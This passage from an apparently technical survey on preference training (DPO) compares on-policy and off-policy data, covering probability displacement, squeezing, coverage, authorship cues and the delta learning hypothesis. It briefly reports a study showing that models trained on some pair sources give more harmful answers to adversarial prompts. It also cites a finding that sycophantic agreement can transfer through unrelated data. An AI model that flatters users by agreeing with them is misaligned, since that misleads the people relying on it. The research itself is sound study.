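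*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fall in the chosen response's probability can even be a good sign, because the probability may have moved to a better response. Suppose tenants prefer a moderately formal letter to a casual one and would like a very formal one best, but the data contains no very formal letter. If the model represents the three levels of formality as 1, 2 and 3 and starts with equal probabilities, the same kind of step as before lowers the casual letter from 33% to 9% and the moderately formal one from 33% to 24%, and raises the very formal one to 67%.

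Song and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with 100 responses that shared 16 features. DPO used comparisons among only half of the responses, but it raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, so comparisons among some gave no information about the rest. DPO still moved probability to responses outside its training data, regardless of their quality.

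Two papers from 2026 add detail to this account without replacing it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still lists similarity between the two responses as the main proposed cause of displacement, and notes that displacement is a particular risk in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracked individual responses through four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. A modified loss cut this share to 4.21%. It pulls a chosen response's probability back towards its original value, and pulls harder as the probability falls.

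A simpler remedy is to add a term that trains the model directly on the chosen responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term, and the chosen responses largely kept their probability, but the study did not test training without it. Razin and colleagues found that adding the term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more.

### Pushing down text that is already unlikely

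The rejected response can cause a different problem, and here its source matters more. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training pushes down a word that the model already considers unlikely. To lower the probability of one word, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of every word $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(p_i-\mathbb 1_i)$$

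where $\mathbb 1_i$ is 1 for the word in question and 0 for all others. The other logits all rise, each in proportion to the word's own probability, so the most likely word gains most. Suppose the letter has reached "Please repair the boiler" and the model has four candidates for the next word. The table shows a single large step, with $\eta=2$.

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "forthwith" | After pushing down "soon" |
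|---|---|---|---|
| soon | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| promptly | 15% | 6% | 27% |
| immediately | 10% | 4% | 16% |
| forthwith | 5% | 0.2% | 7% |

If training lowers the probability of "soon", which the model often writes, every alternative becomes more likely. But lowering the probability of "forthwith", which it rarely writes, makes "soon" even more likely and cuts the probabilities of "promptly" and "immediately" by more than half, though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call the second result the squeezing effect.

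For a single prediction by a simple classifier, they proved that the word training pushes down loses probability and that the most likely of the other words gains it. They describe the other effects as trends. Likely words tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and this effect grows when the word being pushed down is very unlikely or when the model already gives one word most of the probability.

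In DPO, the chosen response supplies an opposite push that cancels the squeeze at the first word where the two responses differ, because both pushes act on the same prediction there, as in the three-response example. After that word, the two responses have different beginnings, so the model predicts the rest of the rejected response in a context where DPO only pushes down.

Responses the model did not write are more likely to contain words to which it assigns low probability. Ren and Sutherland conjecture that this explains the advantage of on-policy data, but their proof does not cover whole responses or the interaction between raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one.

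Their experiments do fit it. They ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 stored pairs, and tracked the probability of many responses, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. Nearly all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they looked at the word the model ranked highest at each position of the chosen response. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these top words rose from −113 to −63. When a model puts this much probability on its top-ranked words, its output easily becomes repetitive.

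They also tested the idea by making the rejected responses more probable before DPO. They fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, and another on the chosen ones alone. Before DPO, the first model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons against the second with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. This is fairly direct evidence that lowering the probability of already improbable text does harm, although the first model was also fine-tuned on twice as many responses.

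*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reports squeezing on Pythia-410M, with the largest drops among responses that were already unlikely. In models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks well below the chosen ones. The loss on these pairs is small, but the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability can stay too large. The mathematical analysis has advanced more slowly, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the same simple classifier, whose features stay fixed during training.

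Switching to on-policy data does not remove the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which train on the model's own samples, also push some responses down. Removing the push altogether would be unwise, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may help explain why DPO copes better with unfamiliar prompts than training on good examples alone.

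### How much of the response space the data covers

Stored comparisons also leave most possible responses untested. Song and colleagues asked how much a dataset has to cover before a training method can be sure of coming close to the best policy. They proved that DPO needs what they call global coverage: the distribution that supplied the data must give reasonable probability to everything that any policy might write. For stored responses sampled from the reference model, this means that one constant $C$ must satisfy

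$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples needs the bound only for policies that stay fairly close to the reference model.

The proof that DPO needs this uses three responses again. Suppose the reference model produces A and B but never C, and the best policy does the same. Suppose also that DPO underestimates the rewards of A and B by only 0.01 each. These equal errors cancel in the DPO loss, but with $\beta=0.1$ they multiply the probability of each response by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$. The probabilities must add up to one, so the missing 9.5% goes to C, which nobody has judged. A method that samples from the model would soon produce C, and the KL penalty would then lower its probability.

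A real language model gives every response a probability above zero, so some $C$ always exists, but it can be enormous. If a landlord letter has a log-probability of −80 and some policy always writes that letter, $C$ must be at least $e^{80}$, or about $5.5\times10^{34}$. The guaranteed limit on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to $C$, so a value this large makes the guarantee useless. DPO may still work, because shared features can let a model judge responses it has never seen, as in the formality example. The data then needs to cover only the features, which is far easier.

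The theorem's reinforcement learning result also has limits. It assumes a reward model with bounded scores, and even policies close to the reference model can differ from it enormously on single responses. Both methods in the theorem learn from the same stored comparisons, but reinforcement learning also samples new responses, scores them and uses them to measure how far the model has drifted. So the result supports sampling from the current model, but it does not show that people need to judge the new samples.

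Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for drift to DPO, measured on the model's own unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. The method still did worse than PPO, so coverage probably does not explain the whole gap.

If people or a reward model do judge new samples, the coverage itself can improve. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses DPO in batches. With a fixed dataset of $n$ pairs, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ now measures how poorly the data covers the best policy, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. When DPO runs in batches, training on the first batch moves the model towards better responses, so the pairs in the next batch contain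 responses closer to the best ones.

Evidence also suggests that DPO generalises imperfectly from one source's responses to another's. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the DPO-implied reward with separate reward models trained on the same pairs. The two were about equally good at picking the preferred response in held-out data from the same source. On data from other sources, the separate reward model did better in over 90% of the experiments, though the average difference was only about 3%. The DPO-implied reward also did worse when the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the model that wrote the responses.

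### Learning to recognise the author

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, training can also lower the loss by learning to tell the two models' outputs apart, without learning anything about quality. WildFeedback's expert version and *DRIFT* both build pairs this way.

The formula from Pan and colleagues for where DPO ends up makes the danger precise. If GPT-4o writes the chosen responses and the model in training writes the rejected ones, independently of each other, the DPO-implied reward at the lowest loss is, apart from a constant,

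$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{GPT-4o}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{own}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is also the log-odds that GPT-4o wrote the response, assuming even odds beforehand. So in this idealised case DPO trains the model on the output of a perfect authorship test. If GPT-4o writes better letters, some of the features that identify it will be features of good letters, but others will just be phrases and layouts it often uses.

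Models do seem sensitive to such habits. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT response affected the probabilities of other ChatGPT responses as if they were all closely related, even when their meanings were very different.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, looked for the effect in safety training. They trained six models with seven or eight billion parameters on pairs from seven sources, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time. They tried to get harmful answers from the trained models with 100 adversarial prompts. The table shows averages over the six models for five of the sources. A response counted as harmful if GPT-4o gave it the worst score on a five-point scale. The last column gives a cruder measure based on keywords.

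| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful, GPT-4o's verdict | Harmful, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% | 85% |
| Best of 11 models' responses | Worst of the same 11 | 22% | 36% |
| People's choice in the original dataset | The other response in that pair | 26% | 74% |
| Best of the model's own responses | Worst of its own | 14% | 54% |

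A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the third and fifth rows. GPT-4o judged the models safest after training on their own responses and least safe when a stronger model had written every chosen response. The source of the pairs made little difference on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The training curves fit the idea that the models had learned to recognise which model wrote a response. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, but fell slowly when the models' own responses were. A linear classifier could also separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but made more mistakes when the chosen responses were the models' own. A loss near zero also means that DPO gives the GPT-4o pairs almost no weight, so the models learn hardly anything more about safety from them.

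Even so, comparing the first and last rows overstates the benefit of using a model's own responses. A reward model ranked those responses, but nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was the safer of the two in each pair. The rows therefore differ in how the pairs were labelled as well as in who wrote the responses. The comparison with the best of 11 models is fairer because a reward model made the choice in both cases. The gap there shrinks to 22% against 14%, and it reverses on the keyword measure, with 36% against 54%.

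The researchers also failed to find which feature revealed the source of each response. They used pairs that combined a human-chosen response with one of the model's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before any changes, 49% when they matched the responses' lengths, 60% when they removed stray formatting and 53% when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. It is well established that the responses in these pairs are easy to tell apart and that the pairs trained less safe models, but it remains a conjecture that the first caused the second. Pairs whose responses were very hard to tell apart did not produce the safest models either, possibly because their labels carried too little information about safety.

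### Why the author should not matter in theory

The main counter-argument is that, under ideal conditions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the pairs. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their rewards. Over many labels for this pair, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

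where $m$ is the margin of A over B. It is lowest when $\sigma(m)=p$, which means that the margin equals the true difference in reward. If the data compares all responses in this way, the policy with the right margins everywhere is the best policy from the original DPO derivation. Collecting ten times as many pairs from GPT-4o gives those pairs ten times the weight in the total loss, but every pair still has its minimum at the same policy.

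This is consistent with the authorship formula, which describes labels that follow from who wrote the response. In the ideal case, people compare the two responses and sometimes prefer the other one to GPT-4o's letter.

The argument needs unlimited data, full coverage and correct labels, and in practice all three are missing. Wrong labels do harm whoever wrote the responses, so they explain the least about why a model learns more from its own. The shortage of data matters more. Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed preference is always 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) shows that with one labelled pair per prompt, the policy with the lowest loss does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Developers avoid this outcome mainly by stopping training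 early, and the model they get then depends on which pairs drove its updates.

Preference datasets fall far short of covering every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset compares two of them for each prompt. What the model learns about the rest depends on how it generalises from those two, so it matters whether they resemble what the model writes.

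The argument also assumes a model flexible enough to get every margin right at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the exact match between rewards and policies holds for a model with a separate parameter for every pair of prompt and response, but real models have far fewer parameters. A model that cannot fit every comparison will fit the most common kinds of response in the dataset best. If those are GPT-4o's letters, the model's errors are likely to be larger on its own letters.

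## Experiments comparing a model's own data with data from other models

In most experiments, a model improves more when it trains on its own responses than on those of other models. Some experiments show no difference, and in a few the model does much better with other models' responses. The results differ partly because the experiments are designed differently. A fair comparison changes only which model wrote the responses and keeps the prompts, the training loss and the source of the labels the same, but few studies do this.

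### The studies that favoured on-policy data

Three studies from 2024 did most to establish the preference for on-policy data. Tajwar and colleagues compared several training methods to separate the effect of sampling from the current policy from the effect of making bad responses less likely. They found that methods with on-policy sampling generally did better. Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed and varied only the source of the responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO as whole methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* According to Pan and colleagues, that study found that a mismatch between the training data and the model harmed DPO more than PPO.

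Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, object that comparing PPO with DPO changes both the algorithm and the data, so one can't tell which made the difference. Tang and colleagues avoided that problem but did not look at how the type of task affects the result. The gap they found was smallest on the general questions from Chatbot Arena. Li and Khashabi also cite three other studies from 2024 in which on-policy data helped very little or did worse than stored data.

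### Two rounds of training in every order

Sun, Li and colleagues ran the most complete comparison, in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained each of three models with two rounds of DPO and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had learned only from example conversations.

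The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many different models. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts at the start of the round. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both datasets, so the labels followed the same standard. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
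|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Others' responses | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Others' | Others' | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Others' | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Others' | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from training on its own responses than on other models' responses. Zephyr did so only after a first round of training on other models' responses. It reached 33.3% when it trained on others' responses first and its own second, and 22.2% in the reverse order.

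Phi-2 got worse in its first round of training on its own responses. This is weak evidence, because all of Phi-2's results fall within about two points of each other, and a win rate of 5% on a test of 805 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. Zephyr's best result also needs some caution, because its answers became three times as long as before training. The win rates are corrected for length, but the correction may not remove the whole effect.

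### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about what people prefer and rarely writes a good response, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality examples. They place Llama-3 in the second stage from the start and Phi-2 in the first throughout, while Zephyr moved from the first to the second after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

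A further experiment tested this on Zephyr with a third dataset, in which Llama-3 wrote both responses in every pair. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like on-policy data, less varied than UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the responses to be better, preferring a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen one 58.8% of the time.

| Who wrote the responses | Zephyr's gain before other DPO training | Zephyr's gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
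|---|---|---|
| Many models (UltraFeedback) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped no more than Zephyr's own, so UltraFeedback's advantage was not due only to its responses coming from other models. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses worked best, even though Llama-3 was still the stronger model on this test (24.6% against 20.8%). Quality alone therefore doesn't explain the second-round result, and some of the benefit probably comes from the responses being Zephyr's own.

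The evidence for variety is less direct. The researchers measured variety by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair, which fluctuated more for UltraFeedback. But UltraFeedback often pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, so its pairs probably differ more in quality than two samples from Zephyr do. This difference could explain the first-round result just as well as variety.

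### The boundary test

The researchers also devised a test that estimates which stage a model is in before any training takes place:

1. Take a sample of prompts for which the dataset holds two responses, and have the current model write two more for each. The researchers used 2,000 prompts.
2. Use a preference model to compare each new response with each stored one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
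3. Work out the share of comparisons that the current model's responses win.
4. If the share is below 50%, train on the stored pairs. If it is above, train on the model's own responses.

The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, in which better responses are more probable:

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

The researchers argue that training works best on responses from whichever source is closer to this ideal. A source is close if it ranks responses in the same order as the preference model. Checking this properly would require the probability of every response under both sources, which is unknown for a dataset written by many models. The researchers therefore assume that each source gives higher probability to its own responses than to the other's. Under this assumption, the current model ranks two responses in the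 same order as the preference model exactly when the preference model ranks the current model's response higher, so the rate of agreement is the win rate from step 3.

The test takes about 3% of the computing needed for one pass of DPO over the full dataset. The table shows the share of comparisons won by each model's own responses. One caption in the paper defines the score as the share won by the stored responses, but only the definition used here fits the algorithm and the results.

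| State of the model | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 40% | 23% |
| After a round on others' responses | 66% | 66% | 25% |
| After a round on its own responses | 69% | 58% | 23% |

The test identified the better source in eight of these nine cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when a score of 58% indicated that using them again would be better. Other models' responses added 8.5 points, while Zephyr's own added only 5.5. The researchers attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons in a separate check. That check used a different judge and was harder, because it compared Zephyr's responses only with the chosen ones from UltraFeedback. The error suggests that scores not far above 50% depend on the choice of judge.

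Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored below 50% throughout and always did better on stored data, as the test predicted. The test was therefore right in 14 of 15 cases, although in several the difference was less than a point. It also can't predict every failure. When the researchers replaced DPO with another loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3 fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in a second round on its own responses, even though the test had indicated using them.

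### Learning from weaker models

In Zephyr's first round, the stored responses were mostly better than what the model could write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for off-policy data in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can learn from two responses, both no better than its own, as long as one is clearly better than the other. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

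In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. When the researchers fine-tuned it on answers with three sections, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three sections to two, the average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three sections, the average barely changed from 5.9.

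Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that DPO converges to explains this overshoot, because it raises the ratio between chosen and rejected frequencies to the power $1/\beta$. If one kind of letter is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Training usually stops well before reaching that factor, but DPO still exaggerates the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and the model's outputs can go beyond anything in the chosen responses.

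The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. Its developers had built their preference data from strong models' responses and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but paired responses from two small models, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat.

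| Training pairs | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu's original preference data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best pair matched the original data, though its chosen model was level with Tülu rather than weaker. The averages also hide the fact that all three chosen models beat Tülu on MATH, a set of competition problems, so Tülu could have learned some mathematics from them as it would from any stronger model. The clearest evidence that weaker models' data can help comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B raised Tülu's score from 76% to almost 80%, although the two models themselves scored only 66% and 39%.

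GPT-4o agreed with only about 80% of the labels, which were based on the rule that the larger model's response is better. Relabelling all the pairs with GPT-4o's verdicts gave Tülu a score of 62.9, slightly lower than before. DPO evidently tolerates a fair number of doubtful labels when the chosen responses are better on average.

Geng and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about a simple classifier. They represent the student and the two teachers as directions in space, and measure each one's skill by its cosine similarity $\alpha$ with the correct direction. Training on pairs moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and this helps if

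$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 s$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ belong to the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The term $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. Take a student with $\alpha_0=0.9$, which is right 86% of the time, and teachers with 0.5 and 0.3, which are right 67% and 60% of the time. The left side is $0.2\times0.19=0.038$, so training helps if $s$ is below about 0.042. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, and most pairs of teachers pass. The condition can fail if the better teacher has more of a fault that the student shares, because training then makes that fault worse.

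Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, Tülu's score rose with the quality gap between the paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's response was preferred to one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse. The gap in these pairs was small and both responses were much better than Tülu's own, so DPO may have made Tülu less likely to produce rejected responses that were worth imitating.

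These results show that off-policy pairs can work even when they are inexpensive to produce. They don't show that weak models' responses are better than a model's own, because the main experiment did not include pairs sampled from Tülu. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models, describes a practical use of off-policy pairs. The developers had responses that no longer improved the model through ordinary fine-tuning, so they paired them with worse ones and trained the model to prefer the better response in each pair.

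### When pairs from two models fail

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much poorer results from the same recipe. They started with a dataset of responses from many models, labelled by a model acting as judge. They kept its prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training on the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better when trained on the original data.

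Like Wang, Chen and colleagues in safety training, they suspect that the models learn to recognise the authors, and they work out how easily a fixed pair of authors gives away the label. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a share $p_r$ of the smaller model's. A classifier that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

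$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. Real pairs had several such clues. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases, and on mathematics problems formatting alone separated one pair of models perfectly. During training, the models' ranking accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on the two-model pairs than on the original pairs, but they didn't get better at the tests.

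As a check, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by their test scores, without using a judge. Compared with two-model data, this raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. It made no real difference for Mistral-7B, and the gains remained well below those from the original dataset. Drawing responses from a wider variety of models seems to help, but the judge's labels contributed more.

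The two studies trained different models and used different pairs of models to write the responses, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Geng and colleagues also tried their recipe on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0. Its one-billion-parameter relative gained nothing in the later study. The method works for some models, and nobody has yet shown how to predict which ones.

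Two more studies raise doubts about what such pairs teach. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematics solutions written by a four-billion-parameter model. All four combinations of right and wrong answers raised the score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including pairs of two wrong answers and pairs with the wrong answer marked as chosen over the right one. Correctness can therefore explain only part of a small gain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from pairs unrelated to agreement.

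When a chatbot is upgraded between a response and its retry, the two responses come from different versions, which produces data of this kind by accident. Across thousands of such pairs, DPO will exaggerate the habits that distinguish the two versions.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues found little extra benefit from improving the chosen responses once they were as good as the student's own. Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. Before training, Tülu scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

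| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 3 points, and changing the chosen one moved it by almost 11. In a second experiment, improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap in reward roughly constant added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only about 1 point.

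They also proved that DPO behaves almost like ordinary fine-tuning when the chosen responses are fixed, the current model writes the rejected ones and $\beta$ is small. In the experiment, DPO of this kind scored 37.6% and fine-tuning on the chosen responses scored 35.8%. Developers who pair a stronger model's rewrite with their own model's response may therefore gain little more from DPO than from fine-tuning on the rewrites.

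Pan and colleagues go too far in inferring that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what the model can learn. Geng and colleagues' best pair took the same model to 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen responses from a three-billion-parameter model, though with over six times as many prompts. The two studies also used different tests. The effects in Pan and colleagues' table come from a chat test, and the same changes moved the mathematics score by only about two points. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests, most of them unrelated to chat. Better chosen responses probably matter most for the style and helpfulness of answers.

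### Mixing both kinds

Li and Khashabi kept the loss and the number of pairs fixed and varied only the source of the responses. A reward model labelled all the pairs, and the mixture drew equally from both sources. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results for two models and two sets of prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Before | Others' responses | Own responses | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
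| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

On-policy and off-policy data did about equally well alone, and the mixture was best every time. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other tests, by about a point. The two sources differed more on individual tasks. With Llama-3.1, on-policy data was ahead by 5.7 points on mathematics questions and 7.0 on coding, but behind by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. The deficits are less certain, because each category contains only part of the test's 805 questions.

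A small share of on-policy data may be enough. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from Tülu itself, Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was only about two points. When they were good, however, truthfulness fell by about two points.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found a clearer advantage for on-policy data. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When trained on responses from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The study attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, and this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the source from that of quality.

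*OffSeeker*, whose title declares that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", trained an agent on preference pairs in which the agent's own fine-tuned checkpoint wrote every response. One round of DPO on these pairs raised the agent's score on GAIA, a test of research tasks, from 47.6 to 51.5. This is evidence that a model can learn from a single batch of its own attempts without sampling again during training, but the experiment does not test preference data from other models.

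### Old and new prompts

Prompts go out of date as well as responses. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same checkpoint of Meta's social chat model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, and 1.6% higher on breadth, which reflects how many users engage.

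In both arms, the model in training wrote the responses it learned from and only the prompts differed, although the paper presents this as a comparison of on-policy and off-policy data. The older prompts contained replies from older models, because a prompt in a chat product includes the earlier turns of the conversation. Recent prompts may also have matched the topics and characters that were popular when the test ran. The result is a good reason to keep refreshing prompts, but it doesn't measure the value of on-policy responses.

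### Which data a model needs

The model's starting quality relative to the dataset explains more of these results than anything else. The same model's responses can be better than one dataset's and worse than another's, so a developer would need to repeat the boundary test for each dataset. A model whose responses are worse than the dataset's has little to gain from training on its own samples. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that preference training on fresh samples mostly reshapes what the model can already do.

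The difference in quality between the two responses in a pair can affect the results. Sun and colleagues drew only two samples per prompt, and two attempts by a weak model are often equally bad. Drawing more samples and keeping the best and the worst would have widened the gap, and Zephyr might then have needed less data from other models in its first round. For stored pairs, a clear difference in quality helps only if it doesn't mainly reflect the different habits of the two writers.

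The task also matters, but its effect is less predictable. In Sun and colleagues' first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses. Li and Khashabi used the same prompts with the closely related Llama-3.1, which gained about the same from either source. The two teams used different preference models to label the pairs, and their training settings may also have differed. Because the advantage varied this much between similar experiments, it is worth measuring on the developer's own tasks, especially outside mathematics and coding.

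On-policy data matters more after the first round. For Llama-3, a second round on the same stored pairs added 0.1 points, while a second round on fresh samples from the model added 10.5, about as much as the first round. Stored pairs or a mixture are a reasonable choice for a single round, but new samples are better for later rounds if the model has become good enough to write them.

None of these experiments used labels from users' behaviour. The researchers used reward models, judges or the sizes of the models to decide which response was better, so they could label new responses as easily as old ones. A tenant's retry is evidence about only the two letters that tenant saw. Once the developer's model writes better letters than those in the log, the developer has to choose between old letters with a user's label and new letters with a model's label, and none of these studies compared the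 two. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tenants' prompts, train a reward model on their retries and use it to label the new letters.

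## Sampling fresh pairs from the current model

A developer can combine users' judgements with responses from the current model in a loop:

1. Take prompts from recent logs, including the conversation before each one.
2. Have the current model write several responses to each prompt.
3. Score them with a reward model trained on users' or annotators' judgements.
4. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.
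5. Train on the pairs with DPO.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Researchers call this iterative DPO when the model trains on a whole dataset before sampling again, and online DPO when it writes new responses for every training step. Both use the same loss.

A prompt whose samples are all equally good gives no useful pair. Nie and colleagues chose the prompts whose samples varied most in score. They found that picking prompts with the lowest average scores was a poor way to find difficult ones, because long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty. That method made role-play and romantic chats four times too common.

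The model also tends to copy the style of the earlier replies in a logged prompt. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, even though the team removed all emojis before the reward model scored the responses. The team now cleans up prompts before training.

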